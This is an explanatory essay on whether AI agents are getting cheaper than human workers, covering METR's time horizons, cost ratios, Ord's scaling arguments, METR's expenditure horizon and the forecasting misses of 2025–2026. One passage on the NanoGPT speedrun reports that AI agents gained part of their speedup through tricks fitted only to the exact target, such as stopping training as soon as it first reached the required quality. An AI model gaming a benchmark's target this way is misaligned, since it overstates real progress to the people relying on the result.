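In a post on the forum LessWrong later in 2026, Anders Cairns Woodruff used METR's published data on individual runs to calculate cost ratios directly. For each model, Woodruff took the tasks it had solved that were about 0.8 to 1.3 times as long as its 50% time horizon, then found the median ratio of agent cost to human cost. This median was roughly 3% for the leading models. It showed no upward trend across successive models, even as their horizons grew from minutes to hours.

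The increase in the horizon might still have come from costly successes on longer tasks, so Woodruff also compared successful runs on tasks of different lengths. The ratio of agent cost to human cost fell as tasks got longer. But agents solve few of the long tasks, and probably the ones that happen to be cheap, so the lower ratio doesn't mean that agents are more efficient at long tasks.

A third calculation limited what the agent could spend. Woodruff defined an affordable 50% time horizon as the longest task for which

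chance of success × chance that a successful run stays within the limit ≥ 50%

and tried limits of one quarter, one eighth and one thirty-second of the human cost. At $120 an hour, the strictest limit allows $7.50 for a two-hour task. From 2024 on, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether there was a limit or not. With a required success rate of 80% instead of 50%, it doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

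Some models are too expensive to meet the strictest limits, so those trends are based on fewer models. Even so, the near-identical doubling times are hard to reconcile with the view that METR's horizons grew because spending on AI rose relative to the cost of human workers.

In February 2026, Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that it would not be surprising if METR's time horizons kept rising partly because of higher inference spending. Woodruff sees such gains as adding to the existing trend, since agents that cost 3% as much as human workers leave companies plenty of room to spend more.

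### Why Ord's hourly costs came out so high

Ord and Woodruff both started from METR's tests but disagree widely about cost. In Woodruff's data, GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29. Someone reading a chart like Ord's would conclude that GPT-5 needed a budget of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range.

The difference comes from how METR calculates the horizon. It fits one curve to tasks of all lengths, so success on a four-hour task can raise the horizon even if the horizon is only an hour or two. Suppose an agent usually solves roughly one-hour tasks for about $1 but needs $10 for the four-hour tasks it can do. With a limit of $1 per task, all the four-hour tasks count as failures, and the fitted horizon is one hour. With a limit of $10, the agent solves some of them, and the horizon rises to 1.6 hours. Ord's method divides the $10 limit by 1.6 hours,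 which gives $6.25 an hour. But the four-hour tasks cost $2.50 an hour, and the agent still solves the typical 1.6-hour task for about $1.

Woodruff found a similar pattern with GPT-5. Once the spending limit exceeded $10, the model's horizon rose from about 2 hours towards 3.5, mostly because of successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. When Woodruff applied a simplified version of Ord's method to several models, it gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times as high as the median cost of solving tasks near the horizon. This ratio varies so much between models that one could appear several times more expensive per hour than its predecessor even if their actual costs were the same.

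This criticism is convincing about the cost of a typical task, but the cost of the median success is too low for a company to use as its spending limit. If GPT-5 solves half of all tasks of a certain length and half of those successes cost more than $1.29, a limit of $1.29 per task would reduce its success rate to one quarter. The company has to set a higher limit, though it will spend much less than that on most tasks. Woodruff's affordable horizon accounts for this, so it is stronger evidence than the 3% figure.

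### How far to trust the 3% figure

The headline figure counts only successful runs, while a customer also pays for failures. If a success costs *S*, a failure costs *F* and the chance of success is *p*, then one success costs on average

S + F × (1 − p) / p

At the 50% horizon, an agent fails once on average for every success, so the cost per success is the cost of a successful run plus the cost of a failed one. If each costs 3% of what a human would, the total is 6%. If a failing agent keeps going and spends five times as much as a successful one, the total is 18%. When Woodruff included failed runs, the median rose noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which had spent heavily on tasks they didn't solve, but hardly changed for most other models.

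Checking can easily cost more than the agent, so measures such as cost-of-pass depend on checking being cheap. At the 50% horizon, an agent needs two attempts on average to succeed. If a person spends 10% of the task's usual time checking each attempt, checking costs 20% as much as having a person do the task, on top of the agent's 6%.

Retries also become expensive on tasks well beyond the horizon, but how expensive depends on how quickly success falls. One possibility is that the agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, so its chance of success halves each time the task grows by one horizon. Another is METR's curve with *k* at 1, which falls much more slowly. If each attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge, checking is free and attempts are independent, a success costs:

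| Task length | Attempts with constant risk | Cost relative to a person | Attempts with METR's curve | Cost relative to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 horizon | 2 | 6% | 2 | 6% |
| 2 horizons | 4 | 12% | 3 | 9% |
| 5 horizons | 32 | 96% | 6 | 18% |
| 10 horizons | 1,024 | 3,100% | 11 | 33% |

If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, a tenfold fall in prices would extend the break-even point only from about five horizons to a little over eight. Better models would extend it much further. In practice, an agent may also fail at the same step every time, in which case retrying won't help.

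Woodruff had to estimate the cost of most runs because METR's records give the total number of tokens, but not how many the agent read and how many it wrote. Woodruff multiplied the total by the average of the input and output prices. Agents read far more than they write, and input tokens are cheaper, so this will often overstate the cost. The estimates were reasonably close to the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks.

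An error of this kind can also hide a trend. Suppose output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens and make up 10% of an older model's tokens but 50% of a newer one's. A simple average of the two prices is correct for the newer model but about twice the correct price for the older one, so the cost ratio could appear flat even though it had doubled.

METR also used different scaffolds, the software that lets a model work as an agent, for different models. A scaffold that wastes fewer tokens makes a model look cheaper. Woodruff found no data with a constant scaffold, but argued that these differences would noticeably affect the trend only if they changed costs many times over. The human costs are uncertain too, especially for the longest tasks, where METR often estimated the time a person would need instead of measuring it.

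Together, these problems could plausibly mean the ratio is off by several times. Agents would still be much cheaper than people on the tasks they can solve, since the estimated ratio is only 3%. The lack of a trend is less certain, because errors this large could hide a doubling or tripling over two years. But even that increase would not support the claim that agents were becoming too expensive to compete with people, because horizons grew far more over the same period.

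### Do longer tasks take disproportionately more tokens?

The cost ratio could rise in future if agents needed ever more tokens per hour of human work as tasks got longer. AISI based its finding that tokens grow roughly in step with human time on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. For each task, its researchers took the run that solved it with the fewest tokens and compared that number with the time the task would take a skilled person. They fitted a power law:

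tokens ∝ (human time)ᵇ

with *b* between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. If token prices and wages stay the same, the cost ratio changes in proportion to human time raised to the power b − 1. With *b* at 1, it is the same for long and short tasks. With *b* at 0.7, a task ten times as long takes five times as many tokens, so the cost ratio halves.

AISI also gives round examples that don't fit this result, with a one-minute task taking thousands of tokens and an hour-long task taking millions. That is about 1,000 times as many tokens for 60 times the work, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. At that rate, a task ten times as long would have a cost ratio five times as high. On the fitted curve, 60 times the work takes only 18 to 60 times as many tokens. The fit is more reliable because it uses all 289 tasks, while the examples are rounded to the nearest factor of a thousand.

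The fit has biases in both directions. More agents have solved the short tasks, so the lowest token count on a short task is more likely to come from an unusually lucky run, which makes the rise in tokens look steeper than it is. The fit also leaves out long tasks that no agent could solve. If those tasks would have needed the most tokens, the true rise is steeper than the fitted one. Dollar costs may also rise faster than token counts if only the most expensive models can do the longest tasks.

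*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a similar relationship for mathematical programming problems. It compared the tokens used per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers. For GPT-5.4, tokens grew with human time to the power of 0.64, so a problem that took people ten times as long took the model about 4.4 times as many tokens. The study tested whether token use would grow faster than human time and found that it grew more slowly. But the fit covers only problems that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time, and human time explains only about half of the variation in tokens on a logarithmic scale.

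On tasks that agents can already do, longer work has not cost disproportionately more. The ratio of agent cost to human cost rises sharply when a model approaches the limit of its ability. In Ord's chart, GPT-5 seemed to approach that limit on tasks lasting between 45 minutes and two hours, even allowing for the flaws in his method.

### The budget up to which an agent matches a person

A cost ratio assumes that the agent and the person finish the same task. In much research there is no finish, because it is nearly always possible to make a program a little faster or a model a little better. For such problems, METR (2026) proposed a measure in July that it calls the expenditure horizon. If s_A(x) is the improvement an agent achieves with *x* dollars and s_H(x) is what a person achieves with the same money,

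expenditure horizon = the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

Agents usually do better than people on a small budget and worse on a large one. METR explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent quickly picks the apples within its reach, which leaves few for a second run. People pick more slowly but can reach higher. An agent that does better than a person with $1,000 may therefore do worse with $10,000, and running it ten times doesn't help much.

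METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 recorded steps.

To estimate what progress costs with human workers, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors. They had spent about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per percent. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions, then scaled these estimates up because they were too low for the records where contributors gave their own figures. This gave about 16 hours per percent, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

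Six models then worked alone, starting from record 78, with up to $10,000 and five days each. When METR reran their solutions to rule out luck, the gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and sped up training by about 1%, while Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300 and sped it up by about 1.5%. METR estimates that all the human work on the contest was worth $250,000, so the agents' contribution was small.

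These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress, which METR considers very uncertain:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people are ten times as expensive, Opus 4.8's horizon becomes 120 times as long. But $14,400 is also more than METR let any agent spend, so using it means assuming that Opus 4.8 would at least have kept the gain it had already made.

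Experiments on rented chips, rather than tokens, made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most of the agents' runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to 32 chips. If the same proportions held at Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon, it spent roughly $330 to $990 on tokens for an improvement that would have cost $3,300 in human labour. Woodruff's calculation leaves out costs like chip rental, which are minor in ordinary software work but not in AI research. The two human contributors whom METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and METR left this out of the human cost.

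According to METR, cheaper experiments would not have lengthened the expenditure horizons much, because the agents had mostly run out of good ideas. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the remaining speedup came from tricks that suited only the exact target, such as stopping the training run as soon as it first reached the required quality.

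The expenditure horizon is a break-even point, so a company that spends that much on an agent saves nothing. It saves most by stopping earlier, when another dollar spent on the agent buys no more than another dollar spent on a person. METR's measure of this saving is

the largest value of (what a person would need to match the agent − what the agent has spent)

If an agent gains 1% for $500 and little after that, the company saves $2,000 by handing the work to people at that point.

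The expenditure horizon also cannot be calculated once agents do better than people at every budget, because the two curves never cross. METR notes that one can still compare the cost of reaching the same score, as the cost ratio does. This limitation may soon matter, because METR tested only older models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that it did not test the newer Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also tested only agents working alone, whereas most researchers use them as assistants.

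### When the AI bill exceeds the payroll

Some companies now spend more on agents than on the people who use them. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, said his team's computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees" (Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It’d Cost Them*). Uber's engineers reportedly used up the company's 2026 AI budget by April.

A company's AI bill can exceed its payroll even when the cost ratio is low. Suppose a team with salaries of $2 million spends $4 million on agents, which do work that would have cost $40 million with people. The AI bill is twice the payroll, but the cost ratio is only 10%. The company may still be wasting money, because it would never have paid people $40 million for that work. If the work is worth $3 million, the company loses $1 million.

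## How did counting cost change the reading of the 2025 slowdown?

In 2025, some commentators were disappointed by GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 and concluded that AI progress was stalling, while others pointed to the fast-rising scores of reasoning models. Ord argued that much of this rise came from using more compute per answer, which companies had to pay for every time. Epoch AI replied that each level of ability soon became far cheaper. Progress in 2026 was faster than almost anyone had forecast, including Ord, who had expected a slight slowdown. But scores alone can't settle the dispute, because they don't show how much was spent to achieve them.

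### Ten times the compute for GPT-4.5

In late 2024, several publications reported that OpenAI was disappointed with a model it had trained with ten times as much compute as GPT-4. The improvement was hard to see, and the model did worse at quite a few things. Similar reports came out about other leading companies. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

Ord discussed these reports in the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours and pointed to how OpenAI had treated GPT-4.5. OpenAI had released GPT-4 with a major announcement, and researchers had needed new benchmarks to measure what it could do. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 quietly, said it wasn't a frontier model, and announced about a month later that the model would be retired that summer. Ord concluded that progress from pretraining had slowed after GPT-4, but acknowledged that this is hard to measure and that some people found GPT-4.5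 impressive.

A tenfold increase in compute buys little even when pretraining works as expected. Pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord puts the exponent that relates it to training compute *C* at about −0.05:

loss ∝ 1 / C^0.05

Halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11%, and the hundredfold increase between earlier GPT generations lowers it by 21%. GPT-4.5 used about ten times the compute of GPT-4, which is half a generation in orders of magnitude, so a modest improvement didn't prove that the formula relating compute to loss had failed. Ord took no position on whether the formula would keep holding, but claimed that adding chips to pretraining no longer brought much practically useful ability.

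### GPT-5 against the fast forecasts

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported METR's results. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. At an 80% success rate, the best horizon had risen only from 20 to 25 minutes.

Readers compared these numbers with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within about two years. One reader, β-redex, called the 25-minute figure strong evidence against the scenario's fastest trend, under which the 80% horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025. Another, Aaron Staley, pointed out that the SWE-bench score forecast in *AI 2027* for the end of August was 85%. The best model had reached 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, so the score had risen about half as much as predicted.

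Ryan Greenblatt reached a milder conclusion two weeks after the launch, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt had thought that heavy spending on RL might bring the 50% horizon to eight hours by then, but it hadn't, and there had been no very large jumps. Even so, the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run.

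These figures help explain how GPT-5 could disappoint people even though progress had not slowed. Its horizon was one and a half times that of o3, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier. That step alone amounts to a doubling every seven months, the historical rate, so it fell short for people who expected every release to speed up progress.

Enough readers took GPT-5 as evidence of slow progress that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", felt the need to respond. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that anyone whom GPT-5 had nudged towards their view had possibly misunderstood that view.

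### How cost entered the argument

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord for 80,000 Hours, thought that people who said pretraining was hitting a wall were very likely right. But he thought pessimists about AI progress as a whole had probably been wrong, because companies had found something else to scale. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) later supported this view. It reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on overall capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of RL.

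Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, didn't accept such gains as progress. Crespo's *Is the “cost of inference” going up or down?* quotes him as saying that developers had "hit a wall of diminishing returns" and that all the gains from new models came from using more tokens. Crespo objected that newer models do better than older ones even with reasoning turned off. That test isn't quite fair, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even in that mode. But AISI's comparison of models with equal token budgets also contradicts Zitron's claim that more tokens explain all the gains.

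In October 2025, Ord accepted that RL improved answers of a fixed length, but thought the effect was too small to drive AI progress. Ord argued that once RL's gains that needed little compute ran out, a gain as large as one GPT generation would take a million times the total training compute. For xAI, that would mean building a million data centres the size of its 200,000-chip Colossus and running them on five years of the world's electricity production. Because longer thinking gives a model more time without making it more intelligent, Ord concluded that companies might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, and that people should expect powerful AI to arrive later.

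Ord also expected a growing gap between what AI could do and what people could afford to have it do. In the interview, he imagined a system two GPT generations beyond GPT-4. Each generation had taken about 100 times as much compute as the one before, so reaching the same ability through inference might take 10,000 times as much for every task. A system that would have done human-level work for $1 an hour would then cost $10,000 an hour. Companies would try to move all kinds of jobs to it at $1 an hour, but it might change little at first if it cost $10,000.

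Ord expected that high price to come down as costs kept falling. He thought that how fast they fell, rather than when a training run ended, would determine when such a system spread through the economy.

Epoch AI's reply in February 2026 focused on that decline. Denain pointed out that Ord's study of agents' hourly costs covered only models that were among the best when they came out, so it couldn't show how much cheaper the same work became afterwards. In a larger Epoch AI study published that September, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of running the imaginary system would fall from $10,000 to $1 an hour in about 3.6 years.

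In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, 725 times less. The cost of matching a given score fell faster in mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than in games (7- to 10-fold). The decline slowed from 75-fold a year when a score was new to 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up.

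Readers of that article raised two objections. Nils Lehr suspected that investors were subsidizing part of the price decline, since AI companies lose money. That may be true of some companies, but Anthropic's customers as a whole have paid more than the inference cost of their answers. A reader called Mira argued that real work also requires retries, checking and a person to approve the result, so the cost of a finished job would fall much more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score. Her objection is harder to answer, because checking answers on a benchmark costs almost nothing.

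### What people meant by "the cost of AI"

Part of the public argument came from people using the same words for different quantities. A customer's bill is

total spending = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

Suppose the price per token halves, a new model uses six times as many tokens per task, and a company gives it ten times as many tasks. Each task then costs three times as much, and the company's total bill is 30 times as high. Meanwhile, the work the old model did may cost a tenth of what it used to.

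Both sides could therefore cite accurate numbers. Zitron pointed to rising bills, and Crespo mentioned a news report that the software company Intuit had spent $20 million on Microsoft's cloud in one year, mostly for OpenAI's models, and was on course to spend $30 million the next. Crespo compared AI to televisions. A $500 set is much better than it was ten years ago, and a household may buy two, but that doesn't mean televisions have become more expensive. AI customers can likewise pay less for the same work, the same for better work, or more for something better still, and many choose to pay the same or more.

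Zitron also thought that AI businesses needed inference costs to fall. The maker of one coding assistant had written that companies like it had bet on costs falling 90%, which would have left them an 80% gross margin. Crespo replied that competitors would have forced them to pass the savings on to customers, and that a company earning a percentage on each sale does better when customers buy more.

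Crespo is right that rising bills don't show that AI has become more expensive for the same work. But this doesn't answer Ord, who was concerned with how much each task costs when a model works at the limit of its ability.

The confusion continued into 2026. In July, the news site Tom's Hardware published *The enduring paradox of the AI economy* (Ferreira, 2026), on how costs can grow out of control while models become more efficient. Ten weeks later it published *The price of AI is crashing* (Martindale, 2026). Both can be true, because a company's bill can grow while the price of a fixed level of ability falls.

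### Four readings of the same period

Whether 2024 and 2025 look like a stall depends on the measure:

| Measure | What happened | How the period looks |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025 | A stall |
| Score at fixed cost | Among the best-value models, GPQA Diamond scores rose about half as fast at a fixed price as they did overall, and mock AIME scores 85% as fast | Steady progress, slower than the headlines |
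| Cost at fixed score | The cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year | Steady and very fast progress |
| Best score at any cost | The doubling time of METR's 50% time horizon fell from 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025 | Acceleration |

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) reports the 13-fold figure, an average over five benchmarks since 2023. METR's time horizon belongs in the last row because METR lets each model work until further spending no longer helps.

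All four readings describe the same models. A researcher asking whether pretraining still produced better models in 2025 had reason to see a stall. A company with a fixed budget saw real but slower progress, and someone who only needed last year's ability saw its cost fall sharply. Anyone who could spend freely saw abilities improve faster than before. People disagreed most when they took one reading as the measure of AI progress in general.

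The measures also changed at different times. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a remarkable acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining results over roughly the past year. By late 2026, even pretraining, which had looked flattest, no longer appeared to have stalled.

### Ord's forecasts for 2026 and after

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, Ord wrote that growing compute had driven much of AI progress since 2020, and that he expected this effect to become about half as strong. It would still be important, but it would no longer be the main factor in the pace of progress or in which company led.

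Ord expected a bit of a slowdown in 2026 and a clearer one from 2027. Companies could still expand RL about tenfold before it used as much compute as pretraining, and perhaps tenfold again, since OpenAI had already used that much more compute on GPT-4.5. Ord also thought companies would return to pretraining for whatever gains remained, and that a new way of using compute might appear.

Forum user Ben West asked whether steady progress through the end of 2026 would be evidence that such a new source had appeared. Ord replied that the remaining room in RL, better engineering and a large delivery of new chips would make the evidence messy.

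Progress sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But METR's work on public models also suggests that progress sped up. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

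Ord's forecast of a slight slowdown in 2026 looks wrong. His forecast that compute would matter less is harder to judge, because METR thinks AI systems doing research probably caused most of the acceleration, and better research can speed up progress even while each tenfold increase in compute brings less improvement. The return to pretraining that Ord expected seems to have happened, with far better results than his wording suggested, although he suspects that the shape of OpenAI's perplexity graph is an artifact. His main forecast is for 2027 and later, so it can't be judged yet.

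### Why most forecasters expected too little

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared 18 months of predictions with what had happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that the general public and superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

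| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

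Todd, who had been more optimistic than most forecasters, hadn't expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. In October, Todd's forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 seemed on track.

Forecasters missed by even more on open problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%, and writes that AI "seems to have" done it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

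Todd gives two reasons for having forecast too little progress. AI had improved faster since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. Ord's argument was in effect a reason to expect a return to the slower trend.

Todd had also misjudged how scores grow when they are low. On the logit scale that Gundlach and colleagues used, going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71 and going from 10% to 20% is a step of 0.81, but going from 10% to 12% is a step of only 0.20. If a score rises from 2% to 4%, a forecast that then adds two points a year will soon be far too low.

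People who thought GPT-5 showed slower progress than *AI 2027* predicted had a point. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, then raised the estimate to about 75% when they had data up to July 2026. The 80% time horizon also fell short of four hours at the end of 2025. But progress can be very fast and still trail a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years.

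### What would test the cost argument

FrontierMath scores rose much faster than Todd expected, but this doesn't refute Ord. Suppose an old model solves 40% of the questions at $1 each and a new one solves 94% at $1,000 each. A customer who can spend only $1 per question may have gained nothing. Ord had warned in February that a benchmark that ignores cost might barely show the problem. Most of the results in Todd's comparison ignore cost, and so does the capability index used to estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled.

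However, spending alone can't plausibly explain the rise. In AISI's tests, using ten times as many tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath. At that rate, rising 54 points, from 40% to 94%, would take about 41,000 times as many tokens (10^(54/11.7)), and a problem that cost $1 would cost about $41,000. The estimate is rough, since AISI used only 12 problems, but it suggests that most of the rise required better models. Those models may still have used much more compute than their predecessors.

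The most direct test would give successive models the same budget per task, counting the cost of failed attempts. If Ord is right, most of the gains since 2025 should disappear at the old budget. AISI's trends under a fixed token limit and Woodruff's time horizons under a cost cap come closest to this test, and progress remained fast in both. Neither covers the record results in mathematics, for which companies have published few costs.

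Another test is how long a record score takes to become affordable. If prices fall 13-fold a year while records become 3 to 18 times as expensive, a customer with a constant budget sees progress at roughly 50% to 70% of the frontier's speed, and the gap that Ord predicted keeps growing. Researchers could check this by recording when each new score first becomes available for $1 per task.

Revenue offers indirect evidence about whether people will pay. In the February discussion, West cited OpenAI's argument that the value of better models was keeping up with their cost, since its compute and revenue had both tripled each year. Ord suspected instead that revenue determined how much compute the company could afford, and he didn't expect the pattern to last. Since then, revenue has grown faster than superforecasters expected, but the total doesn't show how much came from expensive answers.

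Ord has also suggested that long reasoning may bring smaller gains at very large budgets. In a forum comment, Ord notes that GPT-5.6 Sol can take in 1 million tokens at once. To think for longer, it has to replace its earlier reasoning with a summary, and Ord guesses that the capability curve becomes somewhat less steep at that point. Splitting the work among many agents might then become competitive, though they too would have to rely on summaries of each other's work. AISI's agents also summarized their earlier work when it grew too long, and their FrontierMath scores still rose between 1 million and 10 million tokens. This shows that more thinking can keep helping after a summary, but it doesn't show whether it helps as much as before.
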